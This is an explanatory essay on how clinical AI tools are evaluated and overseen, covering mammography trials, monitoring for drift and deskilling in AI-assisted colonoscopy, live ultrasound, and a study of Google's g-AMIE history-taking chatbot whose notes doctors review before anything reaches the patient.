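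The study by Lehman and colleagues came seventeen years after the FDA's approval. Stored records made the discovery possible, but a radiologist could hardly have made it from her own work. There are only about four cancers per 1,000 mammograms, so she would see too few to notice that she was missing slightly more of them.

### The MASAI trial

Researchers in Sweden made interval cancers the main outcome of the MASAI trial from the start. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk ones and two read the higher-risk ones, with the software's marks to help them. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

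*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the control group. Radiologists made 44.2 percent fewer readings with AI (61,248, compared with 109,692 without it). They recalled 1,110 women in the AI group and 1,027 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

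Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported the interval-cancer results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher, so the AI passed, but the trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* emphasises that the AI group had fewer invasive or aggressive interval cancers. There were 75 invasive ones with AI and 89 without, but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as a description.

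Sensitivity did improve significantly, from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, while specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. The interval-cancer rates correspond to about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so the two sensitivities are

$$\frac{338}{338+82} = 80.5\% \qquad \frac{262}{262+93} = 73.8\%$$

The AI group also had more cancers in total, about 420 compared with 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have given them similar numbers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that ordinary reading would have found at the next round, and some may be due to chance. Others may be cancers that would never have caused harm, which doctors call overdiagnosis. All of these raise the measured sensitivity, but overdiagnosis doesn't help the patient. As Sánchez notes, the trial's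 endpoints didn't include overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI is strong evidence that this arrangement is safe in Swedish screening, at least with one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. But because the trial compared two complete arrangements, a very accurate AI with inattentive readers could have produced the same result as a weaker AI with attentive ones. A clinic with less experienced readers would need to know which of these happened before copying the arrangement.

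### The PRAIM study

PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in the German screening programme, counted some of the cases in which radiologists and the AI corrected each other. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI tagged 56.7 percent of the mammograms as normal and applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5 percent. The radiologist read these suspicious mammograms without help, and if she judged one normal, an alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

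Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each chose whether to use the AI. This made the comparison difficult because some radiologists saw in their worklist which mammograms were tagged normal, read those with the AI, and then switched to other software for the rest. The researchers had to change their analysis plan and weight the cases to correct for this.

After weighting, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Before weighting, the recall rates were 44.5 with AI and 38.4 without, so the finding that AI didn't increase recalls depends on the weighting. Several checks supported the weighting, including one in which an imaginary intervention had almost no effect, as expected. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

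The safety net's alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The paper states that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but this may be slightly too strong, because the other radiologist might have flagged some of them. Radiologists in the AI group also found 20 cancers among mammograms that the software had tagged as normal. They recalled 1,905 women to find them, or about 95 for each cancer, compared with fewer than three for each cancer found through the safety net.

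Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts. Each rejection may have spared a healthy woman a recall or left a cancer undetected, and nobody could tell which at the time. Eisemann and colleagues left this question and the interval cancers to an analysis after two to three years of follow-up.

The same follow-up could help show whether the normal tags made radiologists less careful. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the control group (2.3 per 10,000). Automation bias could cause such a difference, but so could radiologists moving doubtful cases to the other software, and the numbers are small. If the tags caused radiologists to overlook cancers, more interval cancers should appear among the tagged mammograms in the AI group.

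The paper also estimates what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7 percent, and the detection rate would have been 16.7 percent higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6 percent. By these figures, the radiologists' review of the tagged mammograms added very little to detection, but without data on interval cancers we don't know how many cancers the radiologists missed in those mammograms.

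A separate experiment shows how a change in sensitivity can mislead. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI, their sensitivity fell from 81 to 75 percent, but their specificity rose from 67 to 86 percent. They missed 39 cancers they had found without AI and found 16 they had missed without it. Radiologists had read the same mammograms in ordinary screening with a sensitivity of 61 percent and a specificity of 98 percent, so the experiment had made them much more suspicious than usual. The researchers had calibrated the AI for ordinary screening, and it may simply have pulled the readers back towards their usual standard.

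### Missing and disputed answers

Dermatologists have the same problem as breast radiologists, because they don't biopsy a mole that looks harmless. In an invented example, an app checks 1,000 moles, 20 of which are melanomas (dangerous skin cancers). It flags 100 moles, including 16 of the melanomas. The dermatologist biopsies all 100 and ten others that worry her, one of which is a melanoma. The clinic knows of only 17 melanomas, so it calculates the app's sensitivity as 94 percent (16 of 17) when it is actually 80 percent (16 of 20).

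A cancer registry might later record the other three melanomas, but the clinic would also have to match each one to a mole in its photographs. It could store the mole's position on the body with the image, and photograph a random sample of unflagged moles again after a year. This would be especially useful for patients with darker skin. Witek, Nowocien and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, report that several studies found lower accuracy in these patients. If the app fails to flag their melanomas and nobody biopsies them, the clinic's own figures won't show the errors.

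Pathologists keep their slides, so they can examine a disputed case again years later. But rereading doesn't settle a borderline case if experts disagree about it. Suppose an AI is right on 90 percent of borderline slides, and the pathologist who scores it is right on 80 percent. If there are two possible diagnoses and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$$

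of the slides. The hospital would record an accuracy of 74 percent for software that is right 90 percent of the time. With the majority opinion of three such pathologists as the standard, the figure would rise to about 82 percent. An AI trained to imitate the first pathologist's habits could score higher than either and still be less accurate. A later operation or a recurrence may reveal who was right in some cases, but treatment can also remove the disease before it does.

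Psychiatrists usually have no tissue or scan that confirms a diagnosis of depression. Agreement between two clinicians who interview the same patient shows how consistent the diagnosis is, but both may make the same mistake. If they have already seen the AI's diagnosis, their agreement with it is even weaker evidence that it is correct. A patient's condition can also change between the AI's assessment and a second interview, so a different answer a month later doesn't prove that the first was wrong. Software that predicts an event, such as admission to a psychiatric hospital, would be easier to check. Radiology's methods could therefore be useful for some mental health products but not others.

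### When treatment changes the outcome

A radiologist who finds a breast cancer can confirm it by biopsy before treatment begins. On a ward, treatment may prevent the deterioration that the software predicted, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. Antibiotics can have this effect with sepsis.

In another invented example, 60 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate if nobody acted on the software's warnings. The software flags 200 patients, including 40 of those 60. The table shows what the hospital would measure, depending on how many of the 40 deteriorations its staff prevent.

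| Deteriorations prevented | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Unflagged patients who deteriorate | Measured sensitivity | Measured positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 67% | 20% |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 10% |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 33% | 5% |

The software is equally good in every row, but its score is lowest where it helps patients most. A hospital that relied on these figures might switch it off just as staff had learned to use it well. If the developer retrained the software on these records, it could also start to rate patients who resemble the successfully treated ones as low risk.

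Hospitals can avoid this by first running the software silently, as two groups of Boston-area hospitals did with sepsis scores. That measures accuracy before anyone acts on the warnings, but it can't detect a decline once staff start receiving them. To check for one, a hospital could withhold a small random share of the warnings and compare outcomes, although this becomes harder to justify the better the warnings work. It could also compare the software's warnings with a measurement made before treatment, such as a blood test taken at the time of the warning, but this works only if the test already shows the problem.

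### Checking how often readers agree with the software

Some warning signs can be spotted without knowing the outcome of each case. Nina Kottler gives the example of a radiologist who accepts 99 of 100 outputs from a tool that is right only 95 times. The radiologist must have accepted at least four of the tool's five errors.

The check is much less informative when a radiologist accepts 95 of 100 outputs. She may have rejected the five errors, or rejected five correct outputs and accepted every error. The check also needs more than 100 scans in practice, because a tool with an average accuracy of 95 percent will make at most one error in about 4 percent of batches of 100. A radiologist who accepts 99 outputs in such a batch may have done nothing wrong.

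Kottler told Diagnostic Imaging that her team is working on comparing AI outputs with radiologists' reports on a large scale, using language models to extract the findings. *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (Hall, 2026) quotes her as saying that this shows where the two agree and disagree, but not sensitivity or specificity. Radiologists then review a sample of the agreements and disagreements and extrapolate to the rest.

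Reviewers also need to check scans on which the radiologist and the AI agree, because both may be wrong. If the two agree on 9,500 of 10,000 scans, and reviewers find three shared errors in a sample of 300 of those, the best estimate is 95 shared errors. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 275. Reviewers also can't find a cancer that isn't visible on the image, so their estimate doesn't replace a cancer registry.

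Any specialty that stores both the AI's output and the clinician's decision can count how often the two agree. To interpret that count, it also needs to know how accurate the AI is on the specialty's own patients. Without that information, a mental health clinic might know that its therapists accept 99 percent of an AI's diagnoses but not how many they should have rejected.

### Drift

The 95 percent in Kottler's example may also become out of date. Drift is a change in an AI system's performance after deployment. Diagnostic Imaging's *From Adoption to Governance in Radiology* (2026) lists changes in patients, scanners, software versions and scanning protocols among the reasons for monitoring. During PRAIM, the developer updated the AI models three times in about 20 months. If Kottler's tool fell to 90 percent and a radiologist accepted 95 of 100 outputs, she would be accepting at least five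 errors, but a check based on the old figure would find nothing unusual.

Software can also behave differently as soon as it moves from old records to current patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports tests of Google's mammography AI in the NHS. On 115,973 stored mammograms, the AI had a sensitivity of 54.1 percent, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader, counting cancers that appeared over the following 39 months. When the researchers then ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the data had shifted enough that they had to recalibrate the threshold for flagging a mammogram.

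A clinic can notice some drift within days by watching how often the software flags a case. For example, Vara set its thresholds to tag about 60 percent of mammograms as normal, so a sudden fall to 40 percent would be a reason to investigate. This works equally well for software that assesses moles or ward patients. But the rate may have changed because the patients did, and it can also stay the same while the software flags the wrong people. The clinic needs confirmed cases to find out whether sensitivity has fallen.

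### How many cases it takes

Suppose a tool's sensitivity was 90 percent and the clinic wants to detect a fall to 80 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, in a two-sided test, and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real fall. The number of confirmed cases it needs is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} + 0.84\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}}{0.9 - 0.8}\right)^2 \approx 86$$

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the chance of noticing a real fall in sensitivity. The square roots reflect how much the measured sensitivity varies by chance. Only people who have the disease count towards the 86, so the total number of patients needed depends on how common the disease is.

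| | Fall from 90% to 80% | Fall from 90% to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases | 86 | 316 |
| Breast screens, at 6 cancers per 1,000 | about 14,300 | about 52,700 |
| Ward patients, at 7 percent prevalence | about 1,230 | about 4,510 |

A breast clinic that screens 1,000 women a month would need more than 14 months to collect enough cases to detect the larger fall, and up to two more years for the interval cancers to appear. To detect the smaller fall, it would need to screen about as many women as were in MASAI's whole AI group. A ward could reach 1,230 patients much sooner, but if staff act on the warnings, the measured sensitivity might fall even if the tool is no worse. Wards therefore have many more cases to learn from than breast clinics, but less reliable evidence of whether the AI was right.

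The calculation also assumes that the clinic knows the original 90 percent exactly. If that figure comes from a small local test or from another hospital, the clinic needs more cases than calculated. In the study of AI as a second reader in NHS breast screening, the developer used 10,000 cases from each centre just to choose a threshold.

### Pooling the data

Hospitals can detect errors sooner by combining their records. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry collects data from hospitals and imaging sites so that they can monitor their AI tools and compare them with those used by their peers. Diagnostic Imaging describes the registry as a way to detect drift before it affects clinical performance, but gives no results from it. The sample sizes needed make early detection difficult for uncommon diseases, because a site has to miss some cases before anyone can count them.

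Pooling helps most when a problem affects every site, such as a faulty software update. A local problem can be hard to see in the average. If sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 percent at one of 20 equally busy hospitals, the average for all 20 falls by only half a percentage point. To detect local problems, the registry has to compare each hospital with the others, and each comparison still depends on how many confirmed cases that hospital has.

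To build an equivalent, another specialty would need to record the software's version and its output for every patient, including patients it didn't flag. It would also need to record the clinician's decision, ideally both before and after seeing the output, and details of the patients and equipment that might explain a change. All of this can come from ordinary records if the software saves it. Outcomes are harder to collect, and each specialty would need a different one.

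| Specialty | Outcome to collect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatology | Biopsy, or a later photograph of the same mole | Patients with unflagged moles may not return |
| Pathology | Diagnosis by several experts who haven't seen the AI's output | Experts may still disagree |
| Hospital wards | Deterioration, with the time of each warning and treatment | Treatment may prevent the outcome |
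| Mental health | Interview by a clinician who hasn't seen the AI's output, or a later event such as admission | No agreed standard for many diagnoses |

Hospitals would also have to define these outcomes the same way, or differences in definition could look like differences in the software's performance, as they did with sepsis.

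## Whether there is time to review before acting

An audit finds errors only after they have reached patients. To stop an error sooner, someone has to review the AI's output before anyone acts on it, or be able to undo the action afterwards. Radiologists can usually do both. A radiologist can look at a marked nodule for as long as she likes before signing the report, and she can still correct the report the next morning if nobody has treated the patient yet.

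Radiology doesn't always allow this much time. Some stroke software sends an alert about a suspected blocked artery straight to the stroke team's phones, sometimes before a radiologist has read the scan. If the alert is false, the team can stand down, but a clot-dissolving drug is hard to reverse once given. In interventional radiology, doctors treat patients by steering instruments through blood vessels while watching live X-ray images. If software highlighted the wrong vessel, the radiologist might have only seconds to notice before blocking it.

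### Marks on live video

Colonoscopy is a good test of what happens without a pause for review, because the AI works on live video and researchers have run dozens of trials. The endoscopist, the doctor who performs the procedure, pushes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining as she slowly pulls it back. She looks for polyps (growths on the lining), especially adenomas, a kind that can turn into cancer. She usually removes them on the spot.

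The software analyses the video as it arrives and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Some systems also play a sound, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that some endoscopists found it disturbing. An examination produces roughly 50,000 video frames, and a polyp may be recognisable in only a few of them.

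An endoscopist can take time to check a false alarm. If the software draws a box around a harmless fold, she can hold the camera still, wash the spot and look from another angle. When the software misses a polyp, no alert prompts her to stop, so she has to notice the polyp herself, either as the camera passes or by going back before it leaves the patient. In Zhou (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a Stanford gastroenterologist describes examining the right side of the bowel a second time or with the camera turned backwards.

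| Act | Time to review first | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a chest CT report | Minutes to hours | Yes, until someone treats the patient |
| Gathering the stroke team after an alert | Very little | Yes |
| Giving a clot-dissolving drug | Minutes | No |
| Removing a polyp | As long as the endoscopist holds the camera still | No |
| Moving past an unmarked polyp | A few seconds at most | Yes, until the camera is out |

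### Tissue the camera never showed

A chest CT covers the whole chest no matter how carefully the radiologist reads it. In colonoscopy, the camera shows only the areas where the endoscopist steers it, and the software can mark only what the camera shows. If a polyp behind a fold never appears on the screen, nobody can find it later by watching the recording.

Suppose a group of patients has 100 polyps. The endoscopist brings 80 of them into view and notices 75 percent of those, so she finds 60. With software that draws boxes around suspected polyps, she notices 95 percent and finds 76. Of the 24 she still misses, 20 never appeared on the screen. If she relies on the boxes and steers less carefully, so that only 70 polyps come into view, she finds 66 or 67 and loses more than half of the software's benefit. A reviewer who watched the recordings would see that she noticed 95 percent of the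 visible polyps, and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

Doctors disagree about whether AI makes endoscopists steer the camera better or worse. In a 2025 letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who search less for polyps might put more effort into bringing the whole lining into view. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that endoscopists will wait for the AI's boxes to appear instead of searching systematically. They point out that current products don't warn an endoscopist who has left tissue unexposed or withdrawn the camera too quickly.

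### Detection, missed polyps and unnecessary removals

Researchers usually measure performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the rate was 44.7 percent with AI and 36.7 percent without, a difference of 80 patients per 1,000. In the 22 trials that reported advanced growths, which include cancers and the adenomas most likely to become cancer, endoscopists using AI found them in only 12 more patients per 1,000. Most of the additional adenomas were therefore probably low-risk. In 2025, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the software because the evidence about its effect on cancer and deaths was too uncertain.

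Researchers can measure missed polyps by examining the same patient twice in a row. In one such multicentre randomised trial, endoscopists missed 13.8 percent of adenomas when the first examination used AI and 36.7 percent when it didn't. This difference is probably larger than AI's true effect, because patients whose first examination was unaided had the second one with AI, which was more likely to reveal what the first had missed. Hidden polyps that both examinations miss also go uncounted.

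The adenoma detection rate doesn't count unnecessary removals, because a harmless polyp isn't an adenoma. Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which AI led endoscopists to mistake normal lining for polyps more often, so AI could plausibly increase removals. To find out, hospitals would have to count the harmless polyps removed with and without AI, as researchers counted biopsies after clinics adopted the early mammography software.

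The benefit is also less consistent than the average suggests. In a three-month trial at Zhou's hospital, the detection rate was 40.1 percent with the software and 41.8 percent without it, and the unit stopped using it. A randomised trial, *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, found no significant gain in adenoma detection either. But experienced endoscopists in that trial found serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancer, in 27 percent of patients when using AI and 11 percent without it.

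### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that some trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because it had made endoscopists worse at working without it, an effect called deskilling.

The researchers studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

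The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed almost the same, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, so the decline may have been mainly in the detection of less dangerous growths.

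On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3 percent. This was about 3 points higher than on the other days in the same months, so the software seems to have helped. But it was about 3 points lower than in the months before the software was introduced. A trial that made only the first comparison would have shown a benefit from the software and missed any deskilling. Zhou objects that this can't explain the results of earlier trials unless we know whether the endoscopists in their unaided groups had also been using AI.

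Another explanation is that something lowered detection on all days, with or without AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record. The endoscopists may also have worked faster, but the study has no data on how long they took to withdraw the camera.

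Detection fell at all four centres, and it fell most at those with the highest rates before AI. Budzyń and colleagues note that this pattern could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period tends to precede a more ordinary one. In that case, though, detection should have risen at the weaker centres.

Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise a polyp. They may have become used to waiting for the AI to draw a box and searched less carefully when they worked without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect a loss of motivation and focus. In their reply to the letters, they call the study hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials.

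### Later studies of deskilling

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
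| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced endoscopists improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. After the researchers removed the software, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, so the trial doesn't rule out a smaller decline than the Polish one. It would also have missed a decline in finding polyps under 5 millimetres.

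Ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling among the less experienced endoscopists. On average, about 17 months passed between their first and last unaided colonoscopies, and they gained experience in that time.

The two studies also differed in that the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish ones alternated between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the software is gone. If so, deskilling might be a problem for a hospital that uses AI in only some of its rooms, but not for one without AI.

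A Japanese study followed 53 endoscopists over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those who started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent continued to improve in colonoscopies without AI, while the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered one centre and that its researchers included developers of the software. It also says the fall in the Polish study was largest among less experienced endoscopists, although the Polish study included none. Over three years, ordinary learning could again hide a loss of skill.

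There is some evidence that AI can help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained without it, but the study included only six people.

These results make a large, lasting loss of skill look unlikely, at least over a few years. They don't settle whether endoscopists who alternate between working with and without AI become less careful on the days without it.

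Radiology has no comparable evidence of deskilling, so on this question radiologists have more to learn from endoscopists than the reverse. Sánchez's search for direct evidence of deskilling in medicine found only the Polish study. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support, but that shows an effect of expectation rather than of months of use. Lehman and colleagues compared the same radiologists with and without the early mammography software, but their comparison can't show deskilling either, because we don't know how well those radiologists read before they started using it.

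### Wrong advice during a live scan

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026), a review for sonographers (the staff who perform ultrasound scans), found no experiment that gave them deliberately incorrect AI suggestions during live scanning, so it is unclear how easily a wrong suggestion would mislead them. The review also found no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers.

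Research on endoscopic ultrasound, in which the doctor scans from inside the gut with a probe on an endoscope, has the same gap. Merola, Sosa-Valencia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 studies of AI for growths beneath the gut's lining in *Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasonography for Gastrointestinal Subepithelial Lesions*. None of the studies set out to measure how often wrong AI advice leads doctors to abandon a correct judgement.

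Experiments on stored images, such as mammograms and pathology slides, are a weak substitute for tests during live scans, because every participant sees the same picture and a wrong suggestion can change only how they interpret it. During a live scan, wrong advice can also change which pictures are taken. For example, Caption Guidance is software that shows the operator how to move an ultrasound probe over the heart and automatically saves clips it rates as good enough. Elnaeem describes a study in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients. Experts judged 98.8 percent of the scans adequate for assessing the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, but only 57.5 percent adequate for assessing the size of the large vein that enters the heart from below. If the software guides the probe to the wrong place, the doctor who reads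 the clips later can't correct the probe's position.

Live scanning could reduce or increase automation bias. A sonographer who doubts a measurement can move the probe and measure again, which a radiologist with a stored image can't do. But she also has to handle the probe and keep up with her list of patients, which leaves less attention for checking the AI. Elnaeem mentions both possibilities, but we can't tell which effect is larger without an experiment.

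Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment on colonoscopy in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI marked the polyps. Zhou explains that the participants watched video sequences, so they couldn't steer the camera. The experiment can therefore show that people search the screen less with AI, but it can't show whether they also expose less of the bowel.

The AI's accuracy may also differ in live use. Merola and colleagues describe a system that distinguishes two kinds of growth. It had an AUC of 0.95 in one group of patients and 0.86 in another group, whom doctors examined with the AI running live. The patients differed, so live use may not explain the drop. But many studies use still images selected by experts, which leave out the poor angles and blurred views of a complete examination.

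Merola and colleagues recommend randomised experiments in which some AI outputs are deliberately wrong and researchers count both the errors that doctors correct and the correct judgements they abandon. Researchers could first do this safely by having sonographers scan a training dummy with known measurements. They would also need to record where each sonographer moved the probe, which the still-image experiments did not capture.

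### Safeguards that work in live procedures

Hospitals can store colonoscopy videos as they store CT scans, along with the boxes the software drew around suspected polyps. A reviewer can check which boxes the endoscopist ignored and look for visible polyps that both the endoscopist and the software missed. This helps the hospital find patterns of error, but the patient may need another colonoscopy to benefit.

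Hospitals can also audit results without watching any video. Norway's national endoscopy registry records how clean the bowel was, whether the camera reached the far end, how long the withdrawal took and whether the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Zhou's hospital tracks each endoscopist's detection rates and withdrawal times, and helps those with low rates. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular periods of work or simulation with the software off. A combined figure could hide a decline in performance without AI if performance with AI improved.

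However, auditing individual doctors this way would be slow. Suppose a hospital wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. It would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies by the same endoscopist before the change and another 820 after it. The Polish endoscopists averaged 34 each in the three months after AI arrived, so collecting the second set would take about six years. The hospital could pool its endoscopists' results and get an answer much sooner, but it wouldn't know whose performance had fallen.

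Having a second reader check before anyone acts is much harder to copy in endoscopy. In breast screening, the second reading can take place hours after the first, because nobody acts until both are done. An endoscopist can't leave the camera in place while a colleague reads 50,000 frames. A nurse or another doctor can watch the screen during the procedure, and the editorial on the Japanese study mentions a trial that used a second observer. But the observer sees the same boxes, has the same few seconds to speak up, and can't see behind a fold that the endoscopist hasn't opened.

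## What changes when the patient is present

Radiologists mostly interpret images that someone else has taken. An endoscopist, by contrast, controls what the camera shows, and in most other consultations what anyone learns depends on the questions the clinician asks. Despite this difference, radiology may still have useful lessons for doctors who talk to patients all day.

### How much contact radiologists have

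The 2012 time-use study is weak evidence for this claim. Radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images, but they didn't necessarily spend the rest with patients. According to Works in Progress, their other work included teaching, overseeing examinations, reviewing orders and talking to other doctors, and radiologists speak to patients only occasionally. One reader, who has a lung CT every year, commented that no radiologist had ever spoken to him.

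The reader of Works in Progress who objected to the 36 percent figure also pointed out that the total included meals and personal time. By his count, radiologists spent 36.4 percent of their time on images and 17.8 percent talking to colleagues. If we count only these two activities, images take up

$$\frac{36.4}{36.4 + 17.8} = 67\%$$

of the time. The study is also older than nearly all the AI software that radiologists now use.

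An average for the whole specialty is of limited use because radiologists differ in how much contact they have with patients. A radiologist who reads scans from home at night may never speak to a patient. A breast radiologist doesn't meet the women whose screening mammograms she reads, but if she recalls one of them for more tests, she may do the ultrasound and biopsy herself and explain what happens next. An interventional radiologist spends the day treating patients.

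The large trials of AI in breast screening tested only the reading of mammograms. Their results may therefore be as hard to apply to an interventional radiologist's work as to a family doctor's. Judging each task by how much patient contact it involves makes more sense than judging a whole specialty that way.

### What the patient's presence adds

Much of the information an AI uses in a consultation comes from contact with the patient. A radiologist who doubts a mark on a scan can look at the same image the software analysed, but a doctor who reviews a consultation sees only what someone asked and wrote down. Even the recorded reason for the visit can be wrong. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) had to exclude two patients because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their chart, in one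 case a concern related to pregnancy and in the other a mental health concern.

Suppose 100 patients each have one fact in their history that should change their treatment, and an AI interviewer uncovers 60 of these facts. A reviewer who reads every transcript perfectly can act on all 60. She may notice that the AI never asked an obvious question, and contact the patient to ask it. If this works for a quarter of the other 40 patients, she learns ten more facts and 30 stay hidden. Software that draws better conclusions from the transcripts wouldn't help those 30 patients.

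A clinician in the room might find some of the 30 without asking. She can notice that a patient limps, smells of alcohol, or looks at a spouse before answering. Nobody writes down most of what a doctor notices, and the doctor may not know which detail mattered until later.

Contact with patients also makes trust and persuasion part of the treatment, which affects when a warning is useful. A radiologist can change her mind before signing a report without anyone knowing. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, considered having AI check its clinicians' decisions when they sent a patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back.

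In radiology, the doctor who requested the scan may have examined the patient and know things the radiologist doesn't, so she can question a report that doesn't fit. This check isn't dependable, because a busy doctor may read only the report's conclusion. In a consultation, the same clinician often asks the questions, makes the diagnosis and starts the treatment. If an AI takes over the questions and a remote doctor approves its advice, nobody involved may have met the patient.

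### AI interviews that a doctor reviews later

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests this arrangement with g-AMIE, a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) that takes a patient's history by text but must not diagnose or recommend treatment. A second program checks each reply for such advice and rewrites the reply if necessary. At the end, g-AMIE summarises what it has learned and asks the patient to correct any mistakes.

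The AI then writes a medical note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor later reads both alongside the full transcript. She can edit them before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. She remains responsible for the decision.

The researchers wrote 60 cases for actors. Each actor played the same case with g-AMIE, with a primary care doctor who had at most about five years' experience, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a doctor's supervision). Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write a note. More experienced doctors then reviewed all the notes without knowing who had done the interview, and a separate group of doctors rated the results.

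| | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Warning signs covered in the interview | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| First-listed diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewing doctor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Raters judged the overall result favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

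The table is a poor measure of the human clinicians' skill. They had no training in this way of working, and they normally talk to patients instead of typing. Doctors also learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis, so the rule against giving a diagnosis may have disrupted their interviews. And a good clinician wouldn't ask about every warning sign on the list.

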